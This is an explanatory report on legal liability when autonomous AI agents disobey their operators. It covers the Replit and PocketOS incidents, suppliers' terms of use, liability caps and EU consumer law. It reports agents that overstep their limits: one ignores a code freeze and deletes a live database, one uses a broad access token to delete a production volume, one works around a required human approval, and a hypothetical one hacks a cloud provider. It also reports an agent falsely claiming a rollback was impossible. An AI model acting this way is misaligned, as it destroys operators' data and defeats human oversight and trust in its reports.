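# Who pays when an autonomous AI agent disobeys its operator and causes loss

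## What disobedience by an agent is, who is involved and what is lost

An AI agent is a software system that works towards a goal over many steps with little human help. It plans actions and carries them out through tools such as a web browser, a database connection or a payment account. Businesses use agents to write code and answer customers, and private users have them book restaurants or sort files. Unlike a chatbot, whose mistakes stay on the screen until a person acts on them, an agent can mistakenly empty a database or spend money straight away, sometimes after the person in charge has expressly forbidden it. Who bears the loss depends on the contracts between the companies involved, negligence law and product liability law, and the answer differs between the EU, the United States and China.

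There is no standard definition of an agent. In spring 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together more than twenty members of the country's legal community to discuss who is liable for what agents do. For that purpose the group settled on three features, set out in IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026): how far the system runs without human intervention, how freely it breaks a goal into sub-tasks and changes course when a first attempt fails, and what it can change in the world. The tools an agent can use limit the damage it can do. Disobedience tends to arise when an agent changes course, because a system that is good at working around obstacles may also work around a rule. The group heard of a coding agent that had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering to approve the release. The head of engineering was off work in another time zone,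 and the agent found a workaround and released the fix anyway.

### Disobedience and its neighbours

Disobedience by an agent is conduct that goes against an explicit instruction or limit from its operator, whatever the cause. The operator is the person or business that puts the agent to work and tells it what to do (some AI companies use the word more narrowly). The term implies nothing about will or motive. If an agent deletes data it was told to keep, the operator loses the same data whether the agent did so because an early instruction had dropped out of the text it was working from, because its training rewarded finishing tasks more than respecting limits, or because it misjudged what a command would do.

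Disobedience is harder to establish when the instruction was ambiguous. If an operator writes "clear out the old records" and the agent deletes last year's invoices, the words allowed that reading. The same problem arises when the operator never stated a limit. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on the support forum of the cloud hosting company Railway, the customer johanstivenrengifo complained that Railway's built-in agent had deleted a database and its disk and replaced them with empty ones. According to the post, the request had been to analyse a connection error. Nobody had told the agent not to delete anything, so the customer would have to argue that the limit was implied, which is harder than pointing to a written ban.

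Clumsy execution means that the agent attempts what the operator asked but does it badly. According to ICAEW, the English accountants' body, McDonald's ended a trial of automated drive-through ordering after customers posted pictures and stories of bacon-topped ice cream and hundreds of unwanted chicken nuggets. The system got these orders wrong without breaking an explicit prohibition. In manipulation by an attacker, an outsider hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the agent reads and follows them. The agent may well break its operator's rules in the process, but the argument afterwards is mostly about security and about a criminal who is usually out of reach.

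An agent can also cause harm by obeying an order, as when a business tells it to break into a competitor's files. This is the easiest case for a court, which can, in the IMDA group's phrase, "look through" the agent to the person who gave the order. Disobedience is an awkward legal problem because the agent acted against its order, so the court can't trace the harm to the person who gave it in the same way.

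A court might treat a misread command as clumsy execution or as a broken rule, depending on how precisely the operator had written the rule. Much of the evidence in a real dispute would concern that point.

AI safety researchers use a related term, corrigibility, for an AI system's disposition to accept instruction, correction and shutdown from those responsible for it. Corrigibility is a property of the system that makes individual acts of disobedience rarer. An agent that breaks a rule because it guessed wrong, and stops as soon as somebody tells it to, has disobeyed but may still be quite corrigible. The agent that released its own bug fix is a more worrying example, because the approval step existed so that a human could say no.

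### The chain of parties

Almost every agent depends on more than one company. The model developer trains the AI model that the agent runs on. The agent provider builds that model into a product, writes its standing instructions, connects its tools and decides when the agent must ask for permission. An infrastructure provider runs the servers, databases and interfaces that the agent acts on. The operator sets the task. A third party is anyone the agent harms who has no contract covering its use.

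IMDA divides the chain more finely, into seven roles, including separate ones for toolmakers, for platforms on which others build agents, and for the individual employee or consumer using the agent. One company can hold several roles at once. The chain complicates liability because control over the model and knowledge of how it will be used lie with different parties. A model developer has the most power over whether the model follows instructions at all, but knows the least about what any given customer will do with it. The operator knows exactly which database matters and can do little about the model's behavior beyond writing rules and withholding access.

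### Replit and Jason Lemkin, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a business-software community, spent part of July 2025 building an app with the agent of Replit, whose platform lets people create software in a web browser. He was "vibe coding", which means describing the software in ordinary language and leaving the code to the agent. Replit was both the agent provider and the host. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish blog post, reproduces a press report that Lemkin had built the whole app on Replit and used its built-in database.

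Lemkin had explicitly declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and by SaaStr's own account had repeated the instruction in eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent kept changing code. When some database queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands against the live database and wiped 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates the start of the serious trouble to 17 July, the eighth day of the project. Lemkin posted about the deletion on 18 July.

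When asked about recovery, the agent wrongly said that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked, according to the posts in LatestLY. The Stack pointed out that Replit's published documentation had described rollbacks as covering database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, explained that the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documents.

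The data was recovered, so the remaining loss was time. Masad called the deletion unacceptable and, NDTV reported, promised to refund Lemkin "for the trouble", without naming a sum. A refund returns some or all of what a customer paid for a service, which may have little to do with what the failure cost. SaaStr was also partly at fault. It admitted that it had never considered that the preview and development versions of the app might share one database, and a defendant in a lawsuit would have relied heavily on that admission.

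### PocketOS, Cursor and Railway, April 2026

The PocketOS case involved more parties. PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its operator gave instructions to Cursor, a coding agent made by Anysphere. Cursor was running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model, and Railway hosted the data. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account of the damage in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

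The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a test copy of the software, when a login credential failed to match. It searched other files and found an API token, a string of characters that works as a key. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it also gave access to everything else in the account. The agent used it to send Railway a single command to delete a storage volume, which held the live database. The whole process took nine seconds. Railway kept the routine backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too.

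The evidence of disobedience is weaker in the PocketOS case than in Lemkin's. The text that the agent produced afterwards cites a rule against guessing and a rule against running destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user asks for them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume at a cloud host is not a git command. Crane describes the rules as consistent with both Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own project rules, without separating the two. Deleting production data plainly went against the sense of these rules, but a lawyer for Cursor or Anthropic would contest whether it broke an explicit limit set by the operator, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a misinterpreted task. The rule against guessing is the better ground for calling the deletion disobedience, since the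 agent had not checked what the volume contained.

The deletion almost certainly happened on Friday 24 April, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database. Crane posted on Saturday 25 April and said it had happened the previous afternoon. The OECD's monitor files the incident under 27 April.

The accounts disagree more seriously about what PocketOS lost, because they were written at different times. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway could not say whether recovery was possible and that PocketOS had fallen back on a three-month-old backup. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* was published on that basis, when the crisis was nearly over. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, got in touch, and Railway restored the data within thirty minutes,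 as both Cooper and Crane confirmed to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. Railway had also kept disaster backups offsite. According to Railway's Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the customer was running again with all its data. Articles that still report three months of lost bookings are out of date.

PocketOS could not have counted on this rescue. When another customer asked for help after a similar deletion on 13 April, a Railway employee replied in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* that deletion through that interface was immediate and permanent.

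The thirty hours still disrupted the rental firms' business. On the Saturday, drivers arrived to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms piece bookings together from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Neither Crane nor Railway mentioned any payment for this. Crane had contacted lawyers. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in it when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* a few days later. Lack of funds is unlikely to be the obstacle to any claim, because SpaceX, then worth about $2.64 trillion, struck a deal in June to buy Cursor (Fortune, 2026).

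The companies also disagreed about who was at fault. Crane put most of the blame on Railway, for accepting such a drastic command without confirmation and for issuing tokens that Crane said nobody could restrict. Railway replied that narrower tokens existed and that this one carried the widest access available, though Abdelwahab granted that the process for creating a token had not made the right choice obvious. Cooper spoke of a "rogue customer AI", which treats the agent as the customer's responsibility. A court that accepted this description would be close to leaving the loss with PocketOS.

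### The "confessions"

In both cases the operator asked the agent why it had done it, and the answers were reported around the world. The Replit agent wrote, "This was a catastrophic failure on my part". Tom's Hardware quoted another exchange in which the agent said it had "panicked instead of thinking". The Cursor agent listed the rules it had broken, and Crane treated the list as an admission on the record.

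An agent's own explanation of why it caused a loss is poor evidence of the cause. A language model asked to explain a disaster generates a plausible explanation from the conversation, which in the Replit case already included the operator's anger and the loss of the database. Live Science noted that such systems also tend to appease their users. The Replit agent said it was to blame for destroying months of work, but it was wrong about whether the work was gone. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he had since learned, he would not have taken the agent's word about the deletion, though the deletion would still have happened.

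A model's written reasoning before it acts, which engineers call its chain of thought, is somewhat better evidence than an apology it writes afterwards on request. Even that reasoning may leave out or misstate the steps that led to the action, as the IMDA group warned. Logs are much better evidence. In the PocketOS case, Railway could confirm from its own logs which command arrived and what access the token carried, and neither fact depends on what the agent wrote later. Logs can show that a rule was in place and that the agent broke it, but they seldom show whether the cause was Anthropic's training, Cursor's design or the way PocketOS worded its rules, which a claimant who must prove fault needs to establish.

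### Four kinds of loss

The most familiar losses are an operator's business data and downtime, such as Lemkin's records and PocketOS's thirty hours of downtime. Once the data is recovered, the operator's remaining claim is for idle staff, manual repairs and annoyed customers, which are real losses but hard to price.

A second kind of loss is a consumer's data or money. The sums are smaller and the claimants weaker, and few of them will hire an expert to examine a model. In July 2025 Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works through typed commands, deleted a user's files after misinterpreting a sequence of commands. The AI Incident Database mentions the case in *Incident 1152*. According to Vanlightly, the user, Anurag Gupta, had only been trying the tool out. Crane lists a worse case, in which a Cursor user asked for help finding duplicate articles and watched a dissertation, an operating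 system and personal files disappear.

Harm to third parties reaches people who never chose to use an agent. PocketOS's customers, the rental firms, had contracts with PocketOS but none with Cursor or Anthropic covering the agent's work. The drivers at the rental counter were a step further removed. A rental firm could therefore have sued PocketOS, making the first victim of the disobedience a defendant as well. The IMDA group built its discussion around an invented case of the same kind with worse consequences. Alice tells her personal assistant agent to sign her up for a popular class at midnight, and to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact. The document with her details is offline for maintenance. Alice is asleep and the class is filling up, so the agent disregards her correct instruction to ask first and hacks into the cloud provider's servers to get the document. The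 provider suffers more downtime, other customers' files become public, and thieves use the leaked data to steal some of those customers' identities.

Finally, an agent can leave its operator with unwanted contracts or payments. An agent that orders goods for a company may buy the wrong quantity, pay too much or buy from a supplier that the company has ruled out. The seller may have acted in good faith and will want to be paid, so the dispute is over whether the purchase binds the company.

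### The legal ideas involved

Contract comes first in practice, because nearly everyone who uses an agent has accepted someone's terms. A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce, and the parties can use it to settle in advance who carries which risk. For example, a liability cap limits how much a supplier must pay, and an indemnity is one party's promise to cover another's losses or legal claims. But a contract ordinarily binds and protects only those who made it, a rule lawyers call privity. PocketOS may have had rights against Cursor under Cursor's terms, but the driver at the rental counter had none because he or she was not a party to them.

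People outside the contract have to rely on tort, the law of civil wrongs. The main tort is negligence, which makes a person pay for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. In a common-law country such as England, Singapore or the United States, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and caused a loss that was not too remote. Each step could be disputed in the PocketOS case. The parties could disagree about whether Anthropic owed a duty to a car-rental firm it had never heard of, how much testing is reasonable for a model that thousands of companies will use in different ways, and whether the model, the missing confirmation step or the token's excessive permissions caused the deletion.

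A court may first need to settle attribution, the legal step that treats the agent's act as the act of a person or company. The agent is not a legal person, so it cannot be sued and owns nothing.

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for harm caused by an activity or thing for which the law makes it answerable, however careful it was. In the classic English case, a landowner's reservoir burst and flooded the neighbouring mine. The modern form most relevant to agents is product liability, which makes manufacturers and some sellers pay for harm from defective products. The claimant must usually still prove a defect, meaning that the product was less safe than the law demands. That can be nearly as difficult as proving negligence when the product is a model that behaves differently from one run to the next.

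Many of these cases depend on whether the loss is pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. If an agent's mistake sets fire to a warehouse, the owner's lost profits follow from property damage, so they are not pure economic loss. If the mistake only makes a rental firm's booking system unavailable on a busy Saturday, the firm's lost income is pure economic loss. Courts in many countries are reluctant to award such losses in negligence, largely because they fear unlimited claims. One outage can cause financial loss to thousands of strangers, to their customers, and so on. Agents work mostly with data, accounts and bookings, so much of the harm they do is pure economic loss, or close enough to it for the parties to argue about whether deleted data counts as damaged property.

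## What the terms of use say about an agent's actions

An operator usually accepts its supplier's standard terms with a click. Under three American suppliers' terms in late 2026, the customer is responsible for what the agent does, and the supplier promises little or nothing about how the agent will behave. The terms cap any remaining claim at close to the price of a subscription. Under the most common of these caps, a firm that pays $200 a month and loses $300,000 because an agent disobeyed could recover at most $2,400.

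### Consumer, business and negotiated terms

Suppliers sell the same agent under different contracts. Private users get consumer terms. A company that buys online gets standard business terms that it cannot change, while a very large customer may be able to negotiate its own.

The type of subscription decides which contract applies, even when the work is commercial. According to Anthropic, its consumer terms cover the coding agent Claude Code when used through a Free, Pro or Max plan. Its commercial terms cover use through a Team or Enterprise plan, or through the API, the interface by which other software calls the model. A freelance programmer who works for paying clients on a Max plan therefore has a consumer contract, with a lower cap and a wider duty to cover Anthropic's losses.

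OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) have applied to consumers outside Europe since 1 January 2026, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) have applied since 8 October 2025. Businesses use Anthropic's undated *Commercial Terms of Service* or OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025. OpenAI revised that agreement in December 2025, according to ConductAtlas (2026), an archive of companies' terms, and kept the same cap. Anysphere's *Terms of Service* cover individuals who sign up for the coding agent Cursor, and its *Master Services Agreement* covers companies. Both are undated. Cursor had become Grok Build by early December 2026, and Anysphere left the business agreement in place.

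Negotiated contracts are mostly confidential. Anysphere's business agreement lets a separate order form override the standard text, so a large customer could use the form to set a higher liability cap. The enterprise agreement of the hosting company Railway includes a service warranty and mutual indemnities that cover damage to third parties. Anthropic also gives American government bodies altered terms, under which only federal law governs their data-protection duties. Large customers can evidently get different terms, but none of these examples shows a supplier accepting the full cost of an agent's mistakes.

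### The clauses side by side

A supplier that provides a service "as is" makes no promise about the service's quality. An exclusion removes whole kinds of loss from a claim, and the cap then applies to what is left. The table lists these clauses and the indemnities in the six standard contracts.

| Terms | Promise about quality | Who answers for the agent's actions | Lost data and profits | Cap on the supplier's liability | Supplier covers customer against | Customer covers supplier against |
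|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer | None ("as is") | User | Both excluded | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is more | Nothing | Nothing; business users cover all claims from their use |
| Anthropic, consumer | None ("as is") | User, for all "Actions" | All damages excluded, even direct ones | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is more | Nothing | All claims from the user's use |
| Anysphere, self-serve | None ("as is") | User, for all code that runs automatically | Profits excluded, data not named | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is more | Nothing | Misuse, breach of terms or law, inputs that violate others' rights |
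| OpenAI, business | Matches its documentation | Customer | Profits excluded, data not named | 12 months' fees; no cap for gross negligence | Intellectual property claims | Breaches, applications the customer builds, its content |
| Anthropic, business | None ("as is") | Customer, for all activity under its account | Both excluded | 12 months' fees | Intellectual property claims | Its inputs, breaches of usage rules |
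| Anysphere, business | Matches its documentation | Customer, for all code that runs automatically | Both excluded, direct or indirect | 12 months' fees; no cap for gross negligence | Intellectual property claims | Infringing data, breaches of the agreement |

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, contain the most explicit clause on agents and apply to both consumers and businesses. Under the clause, the user decides what access, authority and instructions to give "dots and related agentic features", and is responsible for the actions those agents take. The user must also set clear instructions and appropriate limits, and review what the agents do. The clause was added after 11 September 2026, according to a change log kept by ConductAtlas.

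OpenAI's clause does not address an agent that ignores a clear limit. An operator would probably struggle to avoid responsibility by arguing that an action it had forbidden was not taken "on your behalf," the phrase the clause uses. The clause ties the user's responsibility to the decision to use an agent and requires the user to oversee it, so OpenAI would reply that the operator should have caught the mistake.

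Anysphere's clause is narrower but more useful to the supplier in a dispute. It applies to a feature that runs the agent's code without asking a person to confirm each step. A customer who turns the feature on accepts "all risks" of the code it runs, including data loss and system outages. Many people buy a coding agent to avoid approving every command, so the clause will cover much ordinary use.

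Replit, whose agent deleted Jason Lemkin's records, divides the work between itself and its users by topic. For example, Replit supplies guardrails against malicious text hidden in outside material but doesn't guarantee that they will work, and users must screen inputs and validate outputs. Users must also pay Replit's legal costs and damages when something they did on the platform leads to a claim, according to ConductAtlas' *Broad User Indemnification Obligation*.

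In the business contracts, the supplier and the customer indemnify each other against different risks. The supplier will defend its customer against claims that the model copied protected work, but not against a claim that the customer's agent crashed a third party's server. If the server's owner sues the supplier, the customer may have to cover the supplier. Under OpenAI's business agreement, for example, a company that builds an agent on OpenAI's models must cover OpenAI against third-party claims related to that application. All three business contracts exclude indemnities from the liability cap, so there is no upper limit on what the customer could owe under its indemnity.

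Consumers can face the same problem. In the Singapore group's hypothetical case, Alice's assistant broke into a cloud provider's servers after she had told it to ask first. If Alice had been using Anthropic's consumer service and the provider sued Anthropic, Anthropic could require her to pay for its defence and any damages, because she agreed to indemnify it against claims arising from her use of the agent's actions. OpenAI requires an indemnity only from businesses and organisations, so Alice would owe it nothing under that clause.

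### No promise of obedience

Someone suing for breach of contract has to show that the other side broke a promise. None of the six contracts promises that an agent will follow its operator's instructions. Anthropic has consumers acknowledge that the agent's actions may not "operate as you intended", which comes close to describing disobedience. Anysphere disclaims any warranty that its service will achieve an intended result.

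The business agreements of OpenAI and Anysphere warrant that the service will match its documentation, which is the closest they come to a promise about how an agent will behave. Suppose the documentation described a setting that makes the agent ask before every deletion, and the agent deleted a database without asking while the setting was on. The operator could then claim that the product had not worked as documented. But the supplier writes the documentation and has good reason to describe such settings cautiously. OpenAI also promises a match only "in all material respects" and Anysphere only a "substantial" one, so a supplier could argue that an agent that asks 9,999 times out of 10,000 meets either standard.

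This warranty does not cover an operator's own rule, such as Lemkin's code freeze, unless the documentation states that the agent will follow rules of that kind. The same is true of a rule that the agent provider puts in its standing instructions to the model, since those instructions are not a manual for customers. Anthropic's commercial terms contain no documentation warranty, so an operator's claim might fail before the cap becomes relevant.

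### A $300,000 loss on a $200 subscription

Suppose that an operator does prove a broken promise. It has paid $200 a month for at least a year, and it lost $300,000. The contracts give these maximum payments:

| Terms | Cap | Most the operator can recover | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Anysphere, business | 12 months' fees | $2,400 | 0.8% |
| OpenAI, consumer | 12 months' fees or $100 | $2,400 | 0.8% |
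| Anthropic, consumer; Anysphere, self-serve | 6 months' fees or $100 | $1,200 | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, business, test features | $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less | $1,000 | 0.33% |
| OpenAI and Anysphere, business, test features | No liability | $0 | 0% |

The lower liability limits for test features matter because suppliers often release new agent abilities as a beta or preview. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for these features to $1,000 and remove its indemnity. OpenAI and Anysphere accept no liability for them.

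The caps are based only on fees the customer has already paid. An operator in its second month has paid $400 and could recover 0.13% of the loss. Someone on a free consumer plan could recover the $100 minimum, or 0.03%. A twelve-month cap would cover the whole $300,000 only if the operator were spending $25,000 a month.

These figures are maximums, and the exclusions may reduce what the operator recovers. Suppose $250,000 of the loss is revenue from missed bookings and the other $50,000 was spent on emergency repairs, which count as direct loss. Anysphere's business agreement excludes lost revenue "whether direct or indirect", so the operator could claim only the $50,000, which the cap would reduce to $2,400. If the whole loss were missed revenue, the operator would recover nothing.

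The three business contracts differ on gross negligence, which is carelessness far worse than an ordinary lapse. OpenAI's contract lifts both the exclusion and the cap, so the operator could in principle claim the full $300,000. Anysphere's lifts only the cap, which leaves the $50,000 of repairs. Anthropic's makes no exception, so the ceiling stays at $2,400, though the law may not let a supplier limit its liability that far. Gross negligence would be hard to prove from one disobedient act. The operator would probably need evidence that the supplier knew about a serious fault and kept selling the agent without doing anything about it.

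The rules on disputes make small claims even less attractive. Anthropic sends business disputes to a single arbitrator in San Francisco, or in Dublin for European customers. Anysphere requires business customers to sue in one of two Texas counties, within one year for federal claims and two years for state claims. Both companies bar class actions. Few firms would hire a lawyer and an expert on language models to pursue $2,400. OpenAI lets consumers take individual claims to small claims court, which is cheaper and suits a sum of that size.

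### Whom PocketOS could sue in contract

When Cursor deleted PocketOS's live database, PocketOS had a contract with Anysphere for the use of Cursor and another with Railway for hosting. Anysphere buys access to Anthropic's model and builds it into Cursor, which Anthropic's commercial terms allow. PocketOS therefore had no contract with Anthropic that covered this work, unless it had bought the model separately.

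| Parties | Contract covering the event? | What a claim would concern |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS and Anysphere | Yes | The agent's conduct |
| PocketOS and Railway | Yes | The deletion, the access token and the backups |
| PocketOS and Anthropic | No | No claim in contract |
| Anysphere and Anthropic | Yes | Whatever Anysphere had to pay because of the model |
| Rental firms and PocketOS | Yes | The missing reservations |
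| Rental firms and Anysphere, Anthropic or Railway | No | No claim in contract |

The terms in force in April 2026 would govern a claim, and their wording may differ from the autumn text. They already included Cursor's warning that users bear all risks of using the AI's suggestions, since *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) dates the warning to 19 June 2025.

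PocketOS's claim against Anysphere would depend largely on whether PocketOS had let Cursor run commands without confirmation. If it had, the clause on automatic execution makes PocketOS responsible for the data loss. PocketOS could reply that it had accepted the risk of bad code in a test environment, but not the risk that the agent would search other files for a key to the live system. The clause is broad enough to make that argument hard to win. If the setting was off, the clause would not apply, and PocketOS could ask why the agent had acted without permission. A business customer could then claim under the documentation warranty. A small firm that signed up online would have bought the service "as is", with liability capped at six months' fees.

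Anysphere's business agreement also makes the customer responsible for backups and rejects liability for any loss of "Customer Data", which it defines as material the customer submits to Cursor. PocketOS kept its live database at Railway, so it could argue that the clause does not cover that database. Winning that argument would help little, because the general exclusion of liability for lost data is not limited to Customer Data.

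PocketOS would have to base any claim against Railway on the design of Railway's systems, because Railway carried out a command that came with a valid key. The agent's disobedience would matter less. Railway provides databases without a service-level agreement (a promise of a certain standard of availability) unless a customer arranges one with its sales staff. It also advises customers to configure backups for live systems and practice restoring them. Its standard terms limit its warranties and cap damages.

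Any liability caps in PocketOS's contracts with the rental firms would limit those firms' claims. PocketOS could not require Anysphere to indemnify it against those claims, because nobody was alleging intellectual property infringement. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor does not help PocketOS much either, because Anysphere's current agreement lets affiliated companies, including SpaceXAI, enforce the liability limits against customers but gives those affiliates no obligations.

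Anysphere's terms for Cursor disclaim warranties on behalf of the companies that supply its AI models, but the liability cap protects only Anysphere and its affiliates, and the terms deny rights to other outsiders. Anthropic would therefore have trouble relying on that cap if PocketOS sued it for negligence. Anthropic's own terms also contain a cap, but PocketOS never agreed to them, so the cap binds only Anysphere. The operator's best route to an uncapped claim may therefore be to sue Anthropic, even though they have no contract, provided it can establish a duty of care.

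### Why suppliers write such terms

The main justification for these limits is price. Anthropic, in its consumer terms, and Anysphere both state that they would not offer the service without them. There is some support for this, since full cover might be affordable or ruinous depending on how often losses happen. If one customer in 1,000 lost $300,000 each year and the supplier paid in full, the cost would be $300 per customer, which would add an eighth to a $2,400 subscription. If one customer in 125 did, the cost would equal the entire subscription.

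Suppliers also can't see how much each customer could lose. The same $200 plan may serve a student's hobby project and a company whose database is worth millions. If the supplier covered every loss, the student's fees would help pay for the company's losses. The company knows what its data is worth and can buy insurance or negotiate a higher cap.

Finally, operators, not the supplier, decide which access keys the agent can find, whether it may touch live data and where the backups are kept. With a tested backup in a separate account, an operator would lose an afternoon to an incident that might otherwise end its business. This is a good argument for leaving operators with losses that ordinary precautions would have prevented.

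The argument is much weaker when an agent disobeys. OpenAI asks users to set clear instructions and appropriate limits. Lemkin's code freeze was both a clear instruction and an appropriate limit, and the Replit agent still wiped the database. A supplier can reasonably answer that a written instruction is a weak safeguard and that the operator should also have withheld access. But the supplier is selling an agent that takes instructions in plain language, and an operator cannot make the model follow them more reliably.

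The objection to standard terms is that they let every supplier pass this risk to the next customer down. In the worked example, the agent provider pays at most $2,400 of the operator's $300,000 loss, so the operator bears at least $297,600. The agent provider can then try to recover no more than that $2,400 from the model developer, even if the developer's liability cap is much higher. A large agent provider may well pay the developer more than $300,000 a year, in which case a cap equal to twelve months' fees would cover the operator's whole loss.

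For ordinary carelessness, all three business contracts lead to the same $2,400, so a small operator gains little by shopping around. The contracts differ on gross negligence and on the documentation warranty, and those that offer both protections are better for the buyer.

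## When an operator can recover despite the terms

An operator that sues under these contracts must prove that the supplier broke a promise and then defeat the clauses that limit damages. American law makes both difficult for a business. Consumers in the EU have a much better chance. A German company may too, but only if German law governs its contract.

### Finding a broken promise

The supplier's most useful promises are often in its advertising and manuals rather than the contract. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law whose article on sales every US state except Louisiana has adopted, a seller can give an express warranty without meaning to. Any statement of fact or promise about the goods creates a warranty if it becomes part of the "basis of the bargain", according to the New York State Senate's *Express Warranties by Affirmation, Promise, Description, Sample* (2014). The seller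 doesn't have to use the word "warranty", but opinion and praise don't count, according to the same section in Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-313*. For example, "In this mode the agent cannot change files" is a statement of fact, while "Our agent is a joy to work with" is praise.

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane collected statements by Cursor that might qualify. By his account, Cursor's documentation described "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands capable of destroying a live system. Cursor also marketed its Plan Mode as limiting the agent to reading until the user approves a change. The Plan Mode statement is the better basis for a claim, because Anysphere's lawyers would argue that guardrails that "can" stop a command need not stop every one. Crane does not make clear whether PocketOS was using Plan Mode.

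Cursor's later documentation is more cautious. According to Cursor, commands need the user's approval by default, and the settings that relax this rule are only "best-effort guardrails". In one of these settings, Auto-review, a second AI model decides which commands can run without the user's approval. Cursor's *Run Modes* warns that this checker can make mistakes, and *LLM safety and controls* warns business customers that agents with automatic approval might run destructive commands without their knowledge. The same page also lists Auto-review as the default in recent versions, which seems to conflict with the statement that commands need approval by default. An operator that relied on that statement could base a warranty claim on it, and Anysphere would cite the warnings in response.

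The operator would also have to show that the Code applies, since it governs goods and an agent that runs over the internet looks more like a service. FindLaw's *Protecting Consequential Damages Waivers In Software License Agreements* treats most commercial software licences as covered, but the position of cloud services is less settled. Many standard contracts also contain a clause making the written terms the whole agreement, in which case a court may ignore the advertising. The Code's drafters, in their notes in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, treat a disclaimer in a form as incompatible with terms the parties actually bargained over, but a customer who clicked "accept" bargained over little.

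The law can also add promises that the contract omits, called implied warranties. American sellers usually remove them with the words "as is". In England, the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982 requires a business that provides a service to use reasonable care and skill. That duty concerns how the supplier designed and tested the agent, so a single act of disobedience does not breach it. The operator would need to show, for example, that the supplier had never tested whether the agent stopped when told to.

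German law offers operators more protection. In 2006 the Federal Court of Justice classified a contract for the use of software over the internet mainly as a lease, and a lessor must keep the leased item fit for use throughout the term. An operator could argue that an agent that ignores a command to stop is unfit, however carefully the supplier built it. A lessor must also pay damages for defects that existed from the start, even if it was not at fault, although suppliers can exclude this no-fault liability in their standard terms.

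Misrepresentation is a false statement of fact that persuades someone to enter a contract. It is easiest to prove when the statement contains a number the customer can check. Law360's *Anthropic Lied About Pricier Plans, Claude Max Users Say* describes a proposed class action alleging that Anthropic's plans offer far less than the advertised five and twenty times the usage of a cheaper subscription. A claim that an agent "follows your instructions" is much harder to disprove if the agent does so nearly every time.

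Evidence of what the supplier knew would help an operator recover. According to Crane, in December 2025 a member of the Cursor team publicly acknowledged a "critical bug" in the enforcement of Plan Mode. A user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent had acknowledged the instruction and then run more commands. A supplier that kept advertising a read-only mode after learning of such a bug would risk a claim from the next customer, though the advertisement might have been true again if the supplier had fixed the bug before that customer signed up.

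A vendor rarely breaks a promise to an American or British business just because its agent ignored an instruction. The operator has the strongest claim when a control built into the software failed, and a weaker one when the agent ignored a typed instruction, such as Lemkin's code freeze.

An operator could argue that Anthropic's warning, that actions may not "operate as you intended", covers only tasks that the agent was asked to do and did badly, not acts that the operator had forbidden. Courts often interpret unclear exclusions against the company that wrote them, which favours the operator's reading. The same argument is much harder to make against Anysphere's clause on automatic execution.

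### Consumers in the EU

A general warning protects a supplier far less when the customer is an EU consumer. Under the Digital Content Directive of 2019, a digital service must match its contract and perform as consumers can reasonably expect, given the supplier's public statements. A supplier may offer less only if it tells the consumer specifically which characteristic falls short and the consumer expressly and separately accepts this. Accepting a long document with one click is not separate acceptance. Anthropic's warning would therefore probably not defeat a claim by a consumer whose agent deleted files despite a plain ban on doing so.

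When a service is supplied over a period, the directive also requires the supplier to prove that the service met the standard during that time, which helps a consumer who cannot inspect the model. Many free plans qualify too, because the directive covers consumers who provide personal data instead of money, unless the supplier needs the data only to deliver the service or obey the law.

The main question is what a consumer can reasonably expect. Suppliers could argue that everyone now knows agents make mistakes, and every news story about an agent deleting a database strengthens that argument. The consumer can reply that people tolerate mistakes in a difficult task more readily than the breach of a simple prohibition.

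A consumer who wins can ask the supplier to fix the service, reduce the price or end the contract. For a subscription, the refund covers only the period in which the service was faulty. These remedies don't compensate for harm such as the loss of a dissertation. The directive leaves that compensation to national law, and the consumer must then overcome the supplier's liability cap.

The EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993 can remove the cap. A term that the consumer had no chance to negotiate does not bind the consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties. The directive's annex lists terms that may be unfair, including those that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when the supplier performs badly. A $100 cap on any loss is an obvious candidate. The Court of Justice ruled in *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012) that national courts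 must strike out an unfair term and may not rewrite it, so a supplier that sets its cap too low can end up with no cap. France goes further and bans any clause that reduces a consumer's right to compensation for a breach.

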